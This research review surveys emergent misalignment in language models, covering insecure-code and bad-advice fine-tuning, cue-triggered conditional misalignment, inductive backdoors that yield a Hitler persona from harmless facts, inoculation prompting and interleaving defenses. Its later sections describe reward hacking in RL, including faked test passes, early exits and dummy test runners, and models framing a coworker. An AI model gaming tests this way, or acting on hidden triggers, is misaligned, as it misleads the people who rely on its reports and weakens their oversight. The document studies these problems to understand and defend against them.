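These rates come from only nine prompts, with 16 responses to each. In the medical copy, more than half of the misalignment remained, so other parts of the network also contribute. All three datasets consist of advice, which might partly explain the overlap.

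### The data-mediated explanation

A rival account treats emergent misalignment as ordinary generalization, which depends on how similar a new prompt is to the training data. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated similarity of subject from similarity of task. They built datasets for every combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarizing). They fine-tuned models on harmful responses in one combination at a time and tested each model on all twelve.

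Misalignment spread more readily across subjects than across tasks. A model trained on harmful medical tutoring, for example, would tend to be more misaligned when tutoring someone in finance than when summarizing a medical text. Advice and tutoring affected each other strongly, possibly because both tell the user what to do. Prompts also differed in how much room they left for a response that is both harmful and coherent. A question about a risky investment leaves plenty of room, while a request to summarize mathematics leaves very little. Askin and colleagues had a language model rate this property from the prompts alone, and prompts with higher ratings drew more misaligned responses.

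The researchers repeated the experiment in an artificial setting where they controlled everything the model had learned. They trained a small network from scratch on sequences of symbols that stood for steps. Each task had two possible answers, such as the last step or the first. They taught the network to give one kind of answer everywhere, then retrained it to give the other kind for a single combination of subject and task, and measured where else the new kind appeared. Changing the task sharply reduced the spread, even between similar subjects, while changing the subject mattered less.

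The change also spread further for easier tasks, as measured by the network's accuracy before retraining. Askin and colleagues suggest that a network uses the same computations for a well-learned task in every subject, so retraining in one subject alters the task in all of them. Harder tasks are also harder to retrain, which explains some of the effect. After the researchers accounted for this, the trend was weaker but still present, though they tested only six tasks.

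In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) predict, before any fine-tuning, which prompts will draw misaligned responses. They recorded the original model's activations on the training data and on 822 ordinary user prompts, and measured each prompt's distance from the center of the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the center drew more harmful responses after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. They averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer with the strongest correlation, so predictions for single prompts are probably less accurate. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* similarly found that overlap between the activations on training and test prompts could explain differences in alignment scores.

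### Where the two accounts disagree

The simplest version of the persona account says the model has switched to an evil character, so it predicts similar misbehavior whatever the prompt. The data-mediated account predicts less misbehavior on prompts further from the training data. Li and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with models that were only instructed to be evil. In four fine-tuned models, harmfulness fell with distance from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75. When the same models were given the instruction instead of fine-tuning, the average was −0.08. The correlations behind that second average varied considerably, however, and Olmo's was about −0.65 in both cases.

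The accounts also predict different results when the training data is reworded without changing its meaning. If the model learns about a character, harmful medical advice should have much the same effect when rewritten as the output of a computer program. Li and colleagues tested this with medical advice and strange aesthetic preferences, and also turned insecure code into advice. Moving away from the format of ordinary questions and advice cut misalignment by about half on average, which favors the data-mediated account.

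The evidence on shared internal causes is mixed. If every misaligned model relies on the same persona, suppressing that persona's representation should reduce misalignment whatever the training data. Li and colleagues computed a direction for each fine-tuned model by taking the average difference between its activations on misaligned and aligned responses. In Olmo, the directions for medical and financial advice were very similar (0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised it to 15.3%.

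Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that the same toxic persona feature became more active in GPT-4o after training on either insecure code or bad advice. The two groups used different models and methods, which may explain much of the conflict. A direction computed from averages also captures differences in content and style, as Haseeb and Tahir caution about their own directions, so two such directions can look unrelated even if they share a persona feature. Those differences would not explain why removing one of the directions made the medical model worse, and that result is evidence against a single direction for misalignment.

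Other findings are easier to explain with a persona. The educational dataset contained the same code as the original and was presumably about as far from questions about history or money, yet it caused no misalignment. Distance can predict where misalignment will appear, but it does not explain why only one version of the data causes it. Askin and colleagues also found that retraining on good responses in almost any single combination of task and subject brought misalignment close to zero everywhere. If the misalignment consisted of a separate habit for each task, fixing one should not have fixed the others.

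A reasonable combined view is that fine-tuning strengthens features that many subjects share, and that a prompt activates them more strongly when it resembles the training data. Evans's original explanation allowed for this, since he reported more misalignment when questions used the format of the training prompts. The evidence is therefore stronger against a complete change of character than against personas in general. Li and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, so distance may not predict misalignment as well after reinforcement learning.

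### The dispute over measurement

The 20% rate for GPT-4o came from eight questions that the original researchers picked afterward because they produced interesting behavior. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the rate was about 6% on the 48 questions the researchers had chosen in advance. Both figures are well above zero, but the lower one is the better estimate of how often a neutral question gets a misaligned answer.

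Critics also question whether the responses counted as misaligned show a broad change in values. Some read responses from small models fine-tuned on ordinary datasets and found that many had only copied the style of the training data. A model trained on fiction might answer a safety question like a flippant narrator, and one trained on database queries might answer it with a query. A grader can mark both answers as misaligned even though they reflect only the style of the training data. When these critics gave the grader a description of the training data and instructed it to exclude such answers, the measured rates of misalignment fell.

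Defenders reply that the right standard depends on the claim. A single question can be enough to establish that emergent misalignment exists, if the question is far from the training data and the harmful answers are unrelated to that data. Comparing how misaligned two models are requires a broad set of questions and a consistent definition. Definitions vary a good deal, so rates from different studies are not directly comparable. Wang and colleagues count only malicious, illegal or unethical content, which excludes answers that merely express a wish for power. Schreiber and Goldstein measure the difference from a model trained on secure code, which removes whatever damage any fine-tuning would do.

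*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* proposes instead that the model gives harmful answers because it has lost its inhibitions and moved back toward the raw text predictor it was before safety training. Several results count against this as a full explanation. The insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests, and a version of GPT-4o without safety training also became misaligned. Evans adds that models straight from pretraining become misaligned when trained on insecure code, and more so than instruction-tuned models in the same test.

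Small changes to a question can also alter the result. Li and colleagues appended random tokens to the original eight questions without changing their meaning, then scored 30 responses to each version for harmfulness. The scores for versions of the same question varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100 on average, depending on the model. A low rate of harmful responses to a few standard questions is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe elsewhere. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports models that look aligned on such questions but not when a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) sets up a coding context.

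### Why searching for similar text can fail

If a model praises dictators, a search of its training data for similar text might turn up history lessons and novels but would miss thousands of flawed Python functions. Even a search for insecure code could mislead, because the harmful and educational datasets contain identical responses. A method that examines only the responses, not the requests, cannot distinguish the two datasets.

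In some kinds of training, the cause of a misbehavior doesn't appear in the training text. NVIDIA trains a student model to match the token probabilities of specialist models, and Askin and colleagues tested this kind of training with a misaligned teacher. In one experiment, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities on reference answers to math problems. The answers contained only ordinary mathematics, and the teacher had not written them. After training, the student's rate of misaligned responses on medicine and sports averaged 21.8%, compared with 6.7% for the original model. In other runs, the pattern of the student's misalignment across subjects and tasks depended mostly on the teacher and changed little when a different model wrote the training responses.

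Looking for changes inside the model can work better than looking for similar text. Wang and colleagues repeated the first step of their search without the test questions, comparing activations only on the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features that rose most. A developer could use features like these to decide which sources to examine before knowing exactly what the model will do wrong. The toxic persona feature rose noticeably when 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

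If misalignment is strongest on tasks that resemble the training data, as the data-mediated account suggests, a developer can also look for its source by testing many kinds of request and seeing where it peaks. A model that misbehaves most when tutoring, whatever the subject, probably learned to do so from tutoring data or from a closely related task such as giving advice. This would identify only the type of source, and the peak could equally occur because some prompts leave more room for harmful answers.

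Either clue gives the developer only candidates, which still have to be tested by retraining, and the shared internal change can make that test misleading too. Bad advice about health, law or car maintenance produces broad misalignment on its own in each case, apparently through many of the same features. If a mixture contains two such datasets, retraining without one of them may therefore still produce the misalignment.

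## Behaviors that depend on the mixture of training data

In the emergent misalignment experiments, a single bad dataset was enough to change a model. In other cases, a dataset's effect depends on the other data the model is trained on. To show that two sources interact, researchers need the scores of four models: one trained on neither source, one on each source alone, and one on both. Studies of data mixtures often report only some of these scores, so they can show that the mixture matters but not that its parts interact.

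### Harmless facts that identify a person

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether a model can learn something that no single training document states. A single coin toss reveals almost nothing about whether the coin is biased, but models trained only on individual toss results could state whether it was. Models trained on pairs of numbers, x and f(x), could define the function f and compute its inverse. In another task, a model worked out from scattered information that an unnamed city was Paris and used this to answer further questions, without seeing any training examples again in the prompt or writing out its reasoning. The study was motivated by the concern that censoring training data may not work, because deleting every document that states a dangerous fact may leave enough hints for a model to infer it.

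Betley, Evans and colleagues applied the idea to personas in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions about personal details, with answers that matched Hitler's biography. One answer gives Wagner as a favorite composer, which is true of many people. Evans says in an interview with Qureshi (2026) that the team carefully kept political subjects out of the data. The trained model still gave its name as Adolf Hitler and talked about reclaiming territory for Germany. The team got a similar effect with US presidents, including early ones who appear much less often in pretraining text.

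*Conditional misalignment* describes a version with 3,000 ordinary examples added to the 90. Each of the 90 questions also included a request for an unusual answer format. When a test question included the same request, the trained models called themselves Hitler in 31% of responses and gave misaligned answers in 11%. Without that request, they behaved normally.

No single answer identifies Hitler, but we can't infer from this how many are needed. Finding out would require training runs on subsets of the 90, and neither Evans's account nor *Conditional misalignment* reports any. A follow-up by other researchers, *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on all 90 facts. The model identified as Hitler in 71% of tests after two passes through the data and in 99% after five.

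The follow-up varied the number of facts only in the prompt, with no training. As the number grew, the rate at which Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler rose along an S-shaped curve that was steepest near six facts. Kim, Berczi and Ududec extended the test to nine personas and thirteen models, and the rate of identifying as the persona passed 50% within 3 to 10 facts. Models given facts about harmless figures adopted the persona fully with almost no misalignment, while those given facts about harmful figures gave misaligned answers up to 80% of the time. The misalignment therefore comes from the person the facts describe rather than from biographical facts in general.

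These thresholds may not carry over to training. The follow-up's researchers agreed, in reply to a reader, that models given facts in the prompt are largely role-playing because they infer that the user wants a particular character. Three other datasets from the original study, about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, had essentially no effect when placed in the prompt, even with 90 examples.

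An S-shaped curve also does not settle whether the facts interact, because the answer depends on the scale. Suppose the odds of the Hitler persona start at 1 to 4,096 and each fact multiplies them by four. The rate is 0.1% after one fact, 1.5% after three, 50% after six and 98.5% after nine. The facts interact strongly when the effect is measured in percentage points, but not in log-odds, where each fact adds the same amount. The follow-up fits its curve with a model in which evidence adds up in log-odds.

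When this example has twelve facts, removing any one of them lowers the rate by less than 0.1 points. If all the facts are in one dataset, removing that dataset exposes the cause. But if they are spread over several datasets with nine facts in each, the datasets are redundant, so removing any one changes almost nothing.

Screening the examples individually would not help much either. In tests by Kim and colleagues, content filters flagged 3% of the prompts containing biographical facts, compared with 24% to 33% of those that directly asked for the same persona.

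### Benign data that hides misalignment

Flawed data usually makes up a small part of a training mixture. *Conditional misalignment* tested three ways to reduce the effect of harmful examples: mixing them with benign ones, training on benign examples afterward, and rewording the training prompts so that the bad behavior seemed acceptable. All three largely removed misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but these answers often came back when the test prompt resembled the harmful training data.

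In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes. Every recipe with fish or seafood contained a poisonous ingredient, and all the others were normal. They then asked the models pairs of matched questions, such as how to make a quick buck and how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, but it gave misaligned answers to three of the sea-related versions 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7% of the time. Evans mentions advice to steal cargo from ships as one example.

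In another experiment, researchers mixed the insecure-code dataset with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the standard questions with and without a system prompt that told the model to write its answer as a string of Python text but mentioned nothing harmful.

| Model and training data | Misaligned, ordinary questions | Misaligned, questions with a cue | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | below 0.4% | 22.3% | Python format |
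| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | 25.0% | Python format |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | below 2.1% | 31.2% | Python format |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | below 2.1% | 43.3% | Python format |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 benign examples | near 0% | 0.41% | Python format |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% | Educational wording |

All four scores are available, at least roughly, for the mixture of insecure code and conversations. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The rate of misaligned answers was about 20% after training on insecure code alone, in the original study, and below 0.4% after training on conversations alone or on both together. The interaction is therefore about −20 percentage points, which makes this a case of suppression. The rate stayed below 0.4% even when nine-tenths of the data was insecure code, so simple dilution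 is not a good explanation.

These results cannot show whether the two sources also interact in log-odds. If benign conversations reduce the odds of a misaligned answer by the same factor in every model, the reduction would be invisible in a model that already gives almost no misaligned answers.

The suppression was much weaker when the prompt resembled code. In the original study, prompts that evoked a coding context raised GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers from 20% to 65%. With the 90% mixture, the odds of a misaligned answer were lower than in that study by a factor of at least 60 on ordinary questions, but only about 6 on questions in a coding format. This comparison is rough because the two studies worded their coding prompts differently. Even so, a developer who measured only ordinary questions would conclude that 10% benign data had solved the problem.

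Results for individual questions were less regular than the averages. When asked what it would wish for, GPT-4o with the Python prompt gave fewer misaligned answers at some higher shares of insecure code than at lower ones. To check this, the researchers trained six models at each of three shares, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the low point did not overlap. A method that multiplies a fixed score for each source by its share of the data could not predict this pattern, because its predictions can only rise or fall steadily.

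The order of training also seems to matter. When training on 10,000 benign examples followed the insecure code, the rate with the Python prompt was 0.41%, far below the rates for the mixtures, and nearly all of it came from two of the eight questions. But the amounts of data also differed, so order may not be the only reason.

A harmful dataset can tie misbehavior to a cue without any benign data. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model trained only on harmful medical data with a trigger gave misaligned answers in 22.8% of tests with the trigger and in none without it. With the largest amount of benign data tested, the rates were 18.5% and 0.5%. An interaction between harmful and benign data is therefore not needed to explain the pattern. Insecure code, by contrast, has no fixed trigger, and the effects of training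 on it spread to ordinary questions unless benign data prevents this.

The follow-up on the Hitler facts hints at why benign examples can leave the conditional behavior intact. It tested a version of GPT-4.1 that adopted the persona only in the special format, with ordinary answers from an AI assistant added to the prompt. The rate at which the model identified as Hitler fell from 60% to 0% when those answers used the special format, but rose to 72% when they did not. Evidence of how the assistant behaves outside the special format may therefore do little to change how it behaves in that format. The test changed only the prompt, so it does not show that benign training data works the same way.

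### Training prompts that excuse the behavior

The educational version of the insecure-code dataset caused no misalignment in the original tests. *Conditional misalignment* retested that dataset with questions worded as if the user were preparing materials for a class. GPT-4.1 trained on it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, averaged over seven training runs, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording. GPT-4o reached only 0.3%, so the effect depends on the model. The dataset's requests for insecure code greatly limited where misalignment appeared, but they did not make the responses harmless to train on, at least for GPT-4.1.

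Inoculation prompting uses the same idea deliberately. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the bad behavior or makes it plausible, and leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. The hope is that the model will associate the behavior with the instruction instead of becoming worse in general. For the Hitler dataset, the researchers used the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". It prevented the persona in nine of ten training runs when the test had no system prompt. (They left the tenth out of the further analysis.)

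With the instruction restored, the nine models identified as Hitler almost every time, compared with 31% for models trained without it. Some also did so when told "When roleplaying, be funny!", and some even when told never to adopt unexpected characters. Results varied widely between runs. After the request to be funny, the rate was 0% in some models and 90% in others. A different inoculation prompt worked better, because the persona returned only after instructions very close to the original.

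Training a model on its own responses reduced misalignment in some cases. The researchers had GPT-4.1 give deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, then trained it on those answers with the inoculation prompt. When they tested it with the same prompt, 11.6% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's wrong answers. Training on its own responses did not help Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training data lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of misaligned answers from 6.3% to 3.1%. These experiments all used supervised fine-tuning.

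These results complicate attribution, because a dataset's contribution to a behavior can be nearly zero on one set of test prompts and large on another. The definition of the behavior score v(S) therefore has to specify the prompts as well as the behavior. The results don't demonstrate an interaction between data sources, because the researchers changed the prompts within one source and did not add another.

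### The dispute over interleaving

Researchers have disagreed about whether interleaving, which means mixing benign examples among the harmful ones during fine-tuning, prevents emergent misalignment. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports large benefits. In one series of runs on Qwen2.5 models, misalignment was 29.6% with 1% safe data, 3.2% with 5%, and 0.7% with 50%. In another series, it was still 11.3% with 5% safe data. According to *Conditional misalignment*, the defenses study's most effective method selected safe examples to which an aligned model assigned high probability and a misaligned model assigned low probability. This suggests that the choice of benign data matters as well as the amount.

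*When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (ICML 2026) investigated the disagreement using Qwen-2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Much of the conflict came from the test questions. The standard questions are short, and lengthening them changed the measured rate of misalignment substantially in both models. No single property of the added data explained the conflicting results.

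The study also identified a region in the models' activations that predicts whether a benign dataset will prevent misalignment. When the researchers rewrote benign data so that its activations fell in that region, misalignment dropped substantially. Because this was an intervention, it is stronger evidence than the prediction alone that benign data changes what harmful data teaches. But the failure to find one decisive property does not show that several properties interact, because differences in the tests explain much of the gap.

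A similar problem affects claims about how quickly benign data repairs a model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found at first that a few aligned examples erased misalignment almost immediately, but this was largely because the aligned and misaligned examples differed in response length. After the researchers equalized the lengths, they could repeatedly make a model misaligned and then aligned again. This casts some doubt on other fast recoveries, such as the one Wang and colleagues produced with correct health advice in a model trained on insecure code, because code and health advice differ in far more than correctness. Their recovery with secure code is less doubtful, since secure code should look much like the insecure code it replaced.

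*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that mixing GPT-4.1's reports about itself into the training data reduced misalignment more than mixing in ordinary benign examples did. When combined with inoculation prompting, these self-reports also reduced how far misalignment spread from the inoculation prompt to related system prompts.

To measure how a harmful and a benign dataset interact, researchers need to give the same test to models trained on neither dataset, each one alone, and both, then repeat the comparison with deliberately varied tests. If longer questions change the four scores by different amounts, they can also change the measured interaction, so short and long questions could lead to different conclusions about whether the benign data works.

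### Spurious cues from separate datasets

The Python format and the fishing trip are cues that a model learned because they happened to accompany harmful examples. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026) argues that the same thing happens with ordinary data. Developers assemble post-training data from separate blocks, each meant to teach one behavior. If a block also has its own vocabulary or formatting, the model can learn to treat that style as a signal for the behavior. For example, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 called the sum incorrect and then gave 13 as the right answer, apparently because it took the question for a type that calls for contradiction.

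To trace such behavior, Murray and colleagues built a tool called TURF and applied it to Tülu 3, an open model with published training data. A language model first describes each training prompt and each response in ten short phrases. Given a bad response, TURF finds the 1,000 descriptions of training responses that best match what was wrong with it. It then counts the features of the prompts paired with those training responses. Of the features that the prompt behind the bad response also has, TURF selects the one with the highest count.

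Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code in answer to formally worded questions unrelated to programming. TURF linked the code to formal vocabulary, which accompanied 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate", for example, occurs about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those occurrences come from a single coding dataset.

Whether "elucidate" signals code depends on the whole training mixture. If the other datasets used the word just as often in requests for essays, it would be a much weaker cue for code, even with the coding dataset unchanged. This is a good reason to expect datasets to interact, but TURF's match is only a correlation. Murray and colleagues did not retrain the model without the coding dataset to test whether that dataset caused the behavior.

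The researchers did test some other cues by changing the prompts or the data. One math dataset, 6.8% of the supervised examples, often uses the typesetting language LaTeX in its prompts, and many of its responses call a Python library that Tülu 3 cannot run. Adding LaTeX to math problems without changing their meaning increased the model's use of the library by 50%. Accuracy fell because the model often made up wrong results. Reinforcement learning on math problems did not remove the habit. The LaTeX experiment shows that the cue affects the behavior, but not that the dataset's effect depends on the other datasets in the mixture.

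Retraining provides stronger evidence. Tülu 3 tends to end its answers to two-part math problems with "I hope it is correct", and more than 100,000 of its training examples contain this pattern. The researchers trained models on mixtures that varied in how many of these examples were intact and how many had the phrase deleted. Models fine-tuned without the phrase never used it. In the other models, how often the phrase appeared depended on the number of examples of each kind.

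Murray and colleagues conclude that the model learns roughly how often the phrase appears. In the simplest version of this, a model trained only on the original examples always uses the phrase, one trained only on the edited examples never does, and one trained on equal numbers of each uses it half the time. The edited examples then have no effect by themselves but lower the rate by 50 percentage points when the originals are present, which is an interaction. The effects of the two amounts are additive in log-odds, because the odds of the phrase equal the number of originals divided by the number of edited examples. The experiment therefore supports a strict interaction in rates, but this interaction follows from simple averaging and needs no special mechanism.

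In the same study, Murray and colleagues claim more directly, but on weaker evidence, that two blocks of data interact. Tülu 3 rejects true statements about inventions, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Its training data includes about 250 invention questions with false premises, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", which the model should answer by correcting the premise. These questions belong to CoCoNot, a dataset of roughly 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users. Murray and colleagues varied the number of invention questions in the mixture, with and without the rest of CoCoNot. Without the rest of CoCoNot, the model rejected fewer true statements overall, which they say suggests interactions across datasets.

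A lower overall rate does not show an interaction, because CoCoNot could raise the rate by the same amount no matter how many invention questions the model trains on. The experiment could test for an interaction because it varies both sources, but its conclusion is based on the overall shift.

Adding correctly answered questions about real inventions also reduced the wrongful rejections. A developer can therefore fix this kind of problem without removing any training data. But they would not discover that missing examples were a cause by searching the existing sources.

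### Skills that reinforcement learning combines

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can contribute different parts of one behavior. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides a written solution into skills, such as substituting one expression into another, and routing, the choice of which earlier result each step uses. Supervised examples show the two working together, but if each problem comes with only one standard solution, a model may learn the whole sequence as a unit. For example, a model that has only seen sorting followed by taking the median could treat them as a single operation.

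Reinforcement learning can separate them because the model tries variations and the verifier rewards those that work. Let p be the probability that an attempt contains a particular step, Δ the difference in success rate between attempts with and without it, and r the overall success rate. The step is then more common among successful attempts than among all attempts, by:

p(1 − p)Δ / r

Suppose 1% of attempts contain a particular step, and attempts succeed 50% of the time with it and 10% without it. The overall success rate is then 10.4%, and 4.8% of successful attempts contain the step, so training on the successes makes it more likely. This increase disappears if no earlier training has made the step possible, or if the step does not improve the reward. The earlier training and the reward are therefore complements, because the increase requires both. The same is true when the step is a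 way to cheat. For example, documents describing the cheat can make a model try it, and reinforcement learning then rewards it.

Kong and colleagues tested the theory on artificial tasks in which a model applies several transformations to a string of characters. Models trained with reinforcement learning on combined transformations became as accurate on the individual ones as models trained on those directly, and they could also handle combinations they had not seen. Models did best on new combinations when the supervised examples covered every skill and reinforcement learning used combinations missing from those examples. Public models also recombined steps more after reinforcement learning than before it.

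In another experiment, the researchers withheld one skill or one kind of routing from reinforcement learning, then tried to teach it afterward. Adding practice on the missing part alone did not help, but adding exercises that combined it with other parts did. This is good evidence that practicing the parts of a task together helps more than practicing them separately. However, the parts were combined within single exercises, so mixing two environments that each teach one part would not necessarily have the same effect.

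The formula is more direct support for interactions between whole training stages than the string experiments are, but it describes only one round of selection. Both concern useful abilities on tasks with a clear right answer.

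## Rewarded habits that spread beyond their environment

All environments train the same weights, so a habit rewarded in one environment can appear in tasks that environment never covered. The habit can also spread through text, because developers often reuse a model's outputs to train the same model or a later one. Removing the environment prevents this second kind of spread only if developers also remove the reused outputs.

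### From reward hacking to broader misalignment

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward hack in its production coding environments also became misaligned in unrelated tests. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes two versions of the experiment. In one, the prompt described the available hacks. In the other, Anthropic first trained the model on synthetic documents about the hacks, such as invented news articles and research papers, and gave no hints during reinforcement learning. Training on these documents alone did not make the model more misaligned.

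Because Anthropic's environments and Claude's weights are not public, Golechha and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute rebuilt the experiment with open models and tools. They used Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion. The tasks were programming-contest problems, and most of the reward came from passing the tests. A program could pass without solving the problem in three ways: by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, by exiting with a success code before the tests ran, or by changing the test report to "passed".

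The researchers compared three conditions. In the hints-only condition, the prompt described the tricks and asked the model not to use them, and all four models learned to hack in most of the training settings tried. In the documents-only condition, the models first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents, then continued without hints. Both Olmo models learned to hack this way, but neither GPT-OSS model did. In the third condition, the researchers accidentally combined documents and hints, and all four models again learned to hack.

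Misalignment was much less consistent. The table lists each model's average rate of misaligned behavior over a set of tests after reinforcement learning. Entries with two figures show two runs with different random seeds.

| Model | Hints only | Documents only | Documents and hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 4.0% | 12.8%, 10.0% | 10.1%, 14.8% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 6.4% | 6.3%, 5.7% | 5.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1% | did not learn to hack | 2.3% |
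| GPT-OSS 120B | minimal increase | did not learn to hack | significant decrease |

The hints-only percentages are from runs that the researchers picked as the most misaligned. Each average equals the sum of four test rates divided by six, as if the rates on two further tests in Anthropic's original set had been zero. Dividing by four would raise the 12.8% to about 19%.

The researchers repeated the reinforcement learning with the tricks disabled to judge whether hacking caused the misalignment, and compared 95% confidence intervals. In the documents-only condition, Olmo 32B was significantly more misaligned than its no-hack version. The result for Olmo 7B was less clear, despite its higher scores, because its no-hack version had also become more misaligned. Most of the increase in both models came from one test, Frame Colleague, in which the model can frame a human coworker for its own benefit.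 Olmo 7B did so in 65% of cases in one run and 39% in the other. On the broad questions from the original insecure-code study, no model in the table scored above 4.4%.

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. With a larger penalty, models still learned to hack, but their written reasoning often described an honest attempt, and they became less misaligned. Golechha and colleagues treat this as tentative because they tested it in only a few runs.

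### Hacking without broader misalignment

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, June 2026) describes models that learned to reward hack without documents or hints. Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on varied coding environments, some of which they designed so that no single trick would work everywhere. GPT-OSS still found a trick that did, replacing the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. It often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before hacking, while Kimi never said that it intended to hack.

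The habit spread unevenly to new environments. The trained models cheated more than the original models in a chess test against a strong program, and GPT-OSS also found ways around a limit on processors that it had not seen in training. In other environments, the models tried the first exploit they thought of and then gave up, even when a better one was available. They hacked much more on software tasks than on other tasks.

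Neither model became broadly misaligned. Both scored close to zero on Anthropic's tests before and after training, except that Kimi sometimes failed the test about disrupting a monitoring system, both before and after. Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to provoke misalignment by telling the model during training that reward hacking was evil and that it must never do it. Since hacking still earned more reward, the model would have to learn to disobey. Its reward dipped for a while and then recovered, but its misalignment scores hardly changed.

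Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that their models learned a set of tricks instead of a general disposition to cheat. Both models were capable of emergent misalignment, because supervised fine-tuning on bad examples produced it. The reinforcement learning may have been too short or poorly tuned. They also suggest that documents about hacking may lead a model to treat hacking as a single trait, perhaps one that belongs to a malicious persona. In that case, a model would need both the documents and the rewards to become broadly misaligned.

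### Documents and rewards in a two-by-two comparison

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) report all four conditions needed to test this in a single model, although their aim was to find out whether training on documents could protect a model from the effects of later reward hacking, much as inoculation prompting does with an instruction in the training prompts. They generated about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws, mixed them with an equal amount of ordinary text, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. An honest solution would fail these tests, but the model could pass by hard-coding the expected outputs or by exiting before the tests ran.

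The documents seemed to work at first. The model spoke well of reward hacking, defended this view in debates and approved of its own hacks. But after reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than a model that had learned to hack without reading the documents.

The table combines the three studies. The Llama figures are Jose and Stastny's misalignment scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. They exclude the test about disrupting a monitoring system. The percentages come from the UK replication. Only the four Llama results share both a model and a setup.

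| | No reinforcement learning on hackable tasks | Reinforcement learning on hackable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No documents about hacking | Llama: 0.265. Other models: starting point for comparison | Llama: 0.298. Olmo and GPT-OSS 20B, with hints: 4.0% to 6.4%. GPT-OSS 120B, with hints: minimal increase. GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi, no hints: near zero |
| Documents about hacking | Llama: 0.298. Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B: significant increase. Olmo 7B and GPT-OSS 20B: no significant change | Llama: 0.432. Olmo, no hints: 5.7% to 12.8%. Olmo, with hints: 5.6% to 14.8%. GPT-OSS 20B, with hints: 2.3%. GPT-OSS 120B, with hints: significant decrease |

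In Llama, the documents and the reinforcement learning each raise the score by 0.033 alone. With both, the score is 0.432, compared with 0.331 if their effects were additive, so the interaction is about 0.10. The choice of scale makes almost no difference, since adding the effects in log-odds would give 0.333 and multiplying the ratios would give 0.335.

When Jose and Stastny repaired the environment so that hacking no longer worked, reinforcement learning took the model with documents only to 0.334. Most of the increase therefore depends on rewards for hacking, not on reinforcement learning in general. The documents led the model to discover the hacks sooner, but models with and without them ended up hacking nearly 100% of the time, so a higher final rate of hacking cannot explain the difference between them.

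These results still warrant caution. The scores for reinforcement learning are averages of five runs without documents and four with them, but the researchers trained on the documents only once, so the effect of chance at that stage is unknown. Their significance tests compare hackers with and without documents (p = 0.016 on this measure) and do not test the interaction itself. Including the excluded test would shrink the interaction in the overall score, because the documents alone raised misalignment on that test from about 0 to about 0.9, leaving little room for reinforcement learning to add anything.

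A second experiment in the same study is closer to pure complementarity. Jose and Stastny wrote about 19,000 documents claiming that reward hackers tend to judge actions by their consequences. Llama made such judgments substantially more often only when it trained on these documents and then learned to hack, not after either step alone. A developer who noticed this harmless behavior and examined the coding environment would find nothing about ethics there, and testing the model right after it trained on the documents would have shown little change.

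The contrast between the UK replication and Yudelson and Ivanov's study is much weaker evidence for an interaction. The two studies used different environments, hints and graders, and shared only one model, GPT-OSS 120B. In the UK study, that model learned to hack when given documents and hints, but its misalignment went down, so documents do not seem to be what it needed to become misaligned. Other models in the UK study became somewhat misaligned with hints but no documents, so documents are not always necessary.

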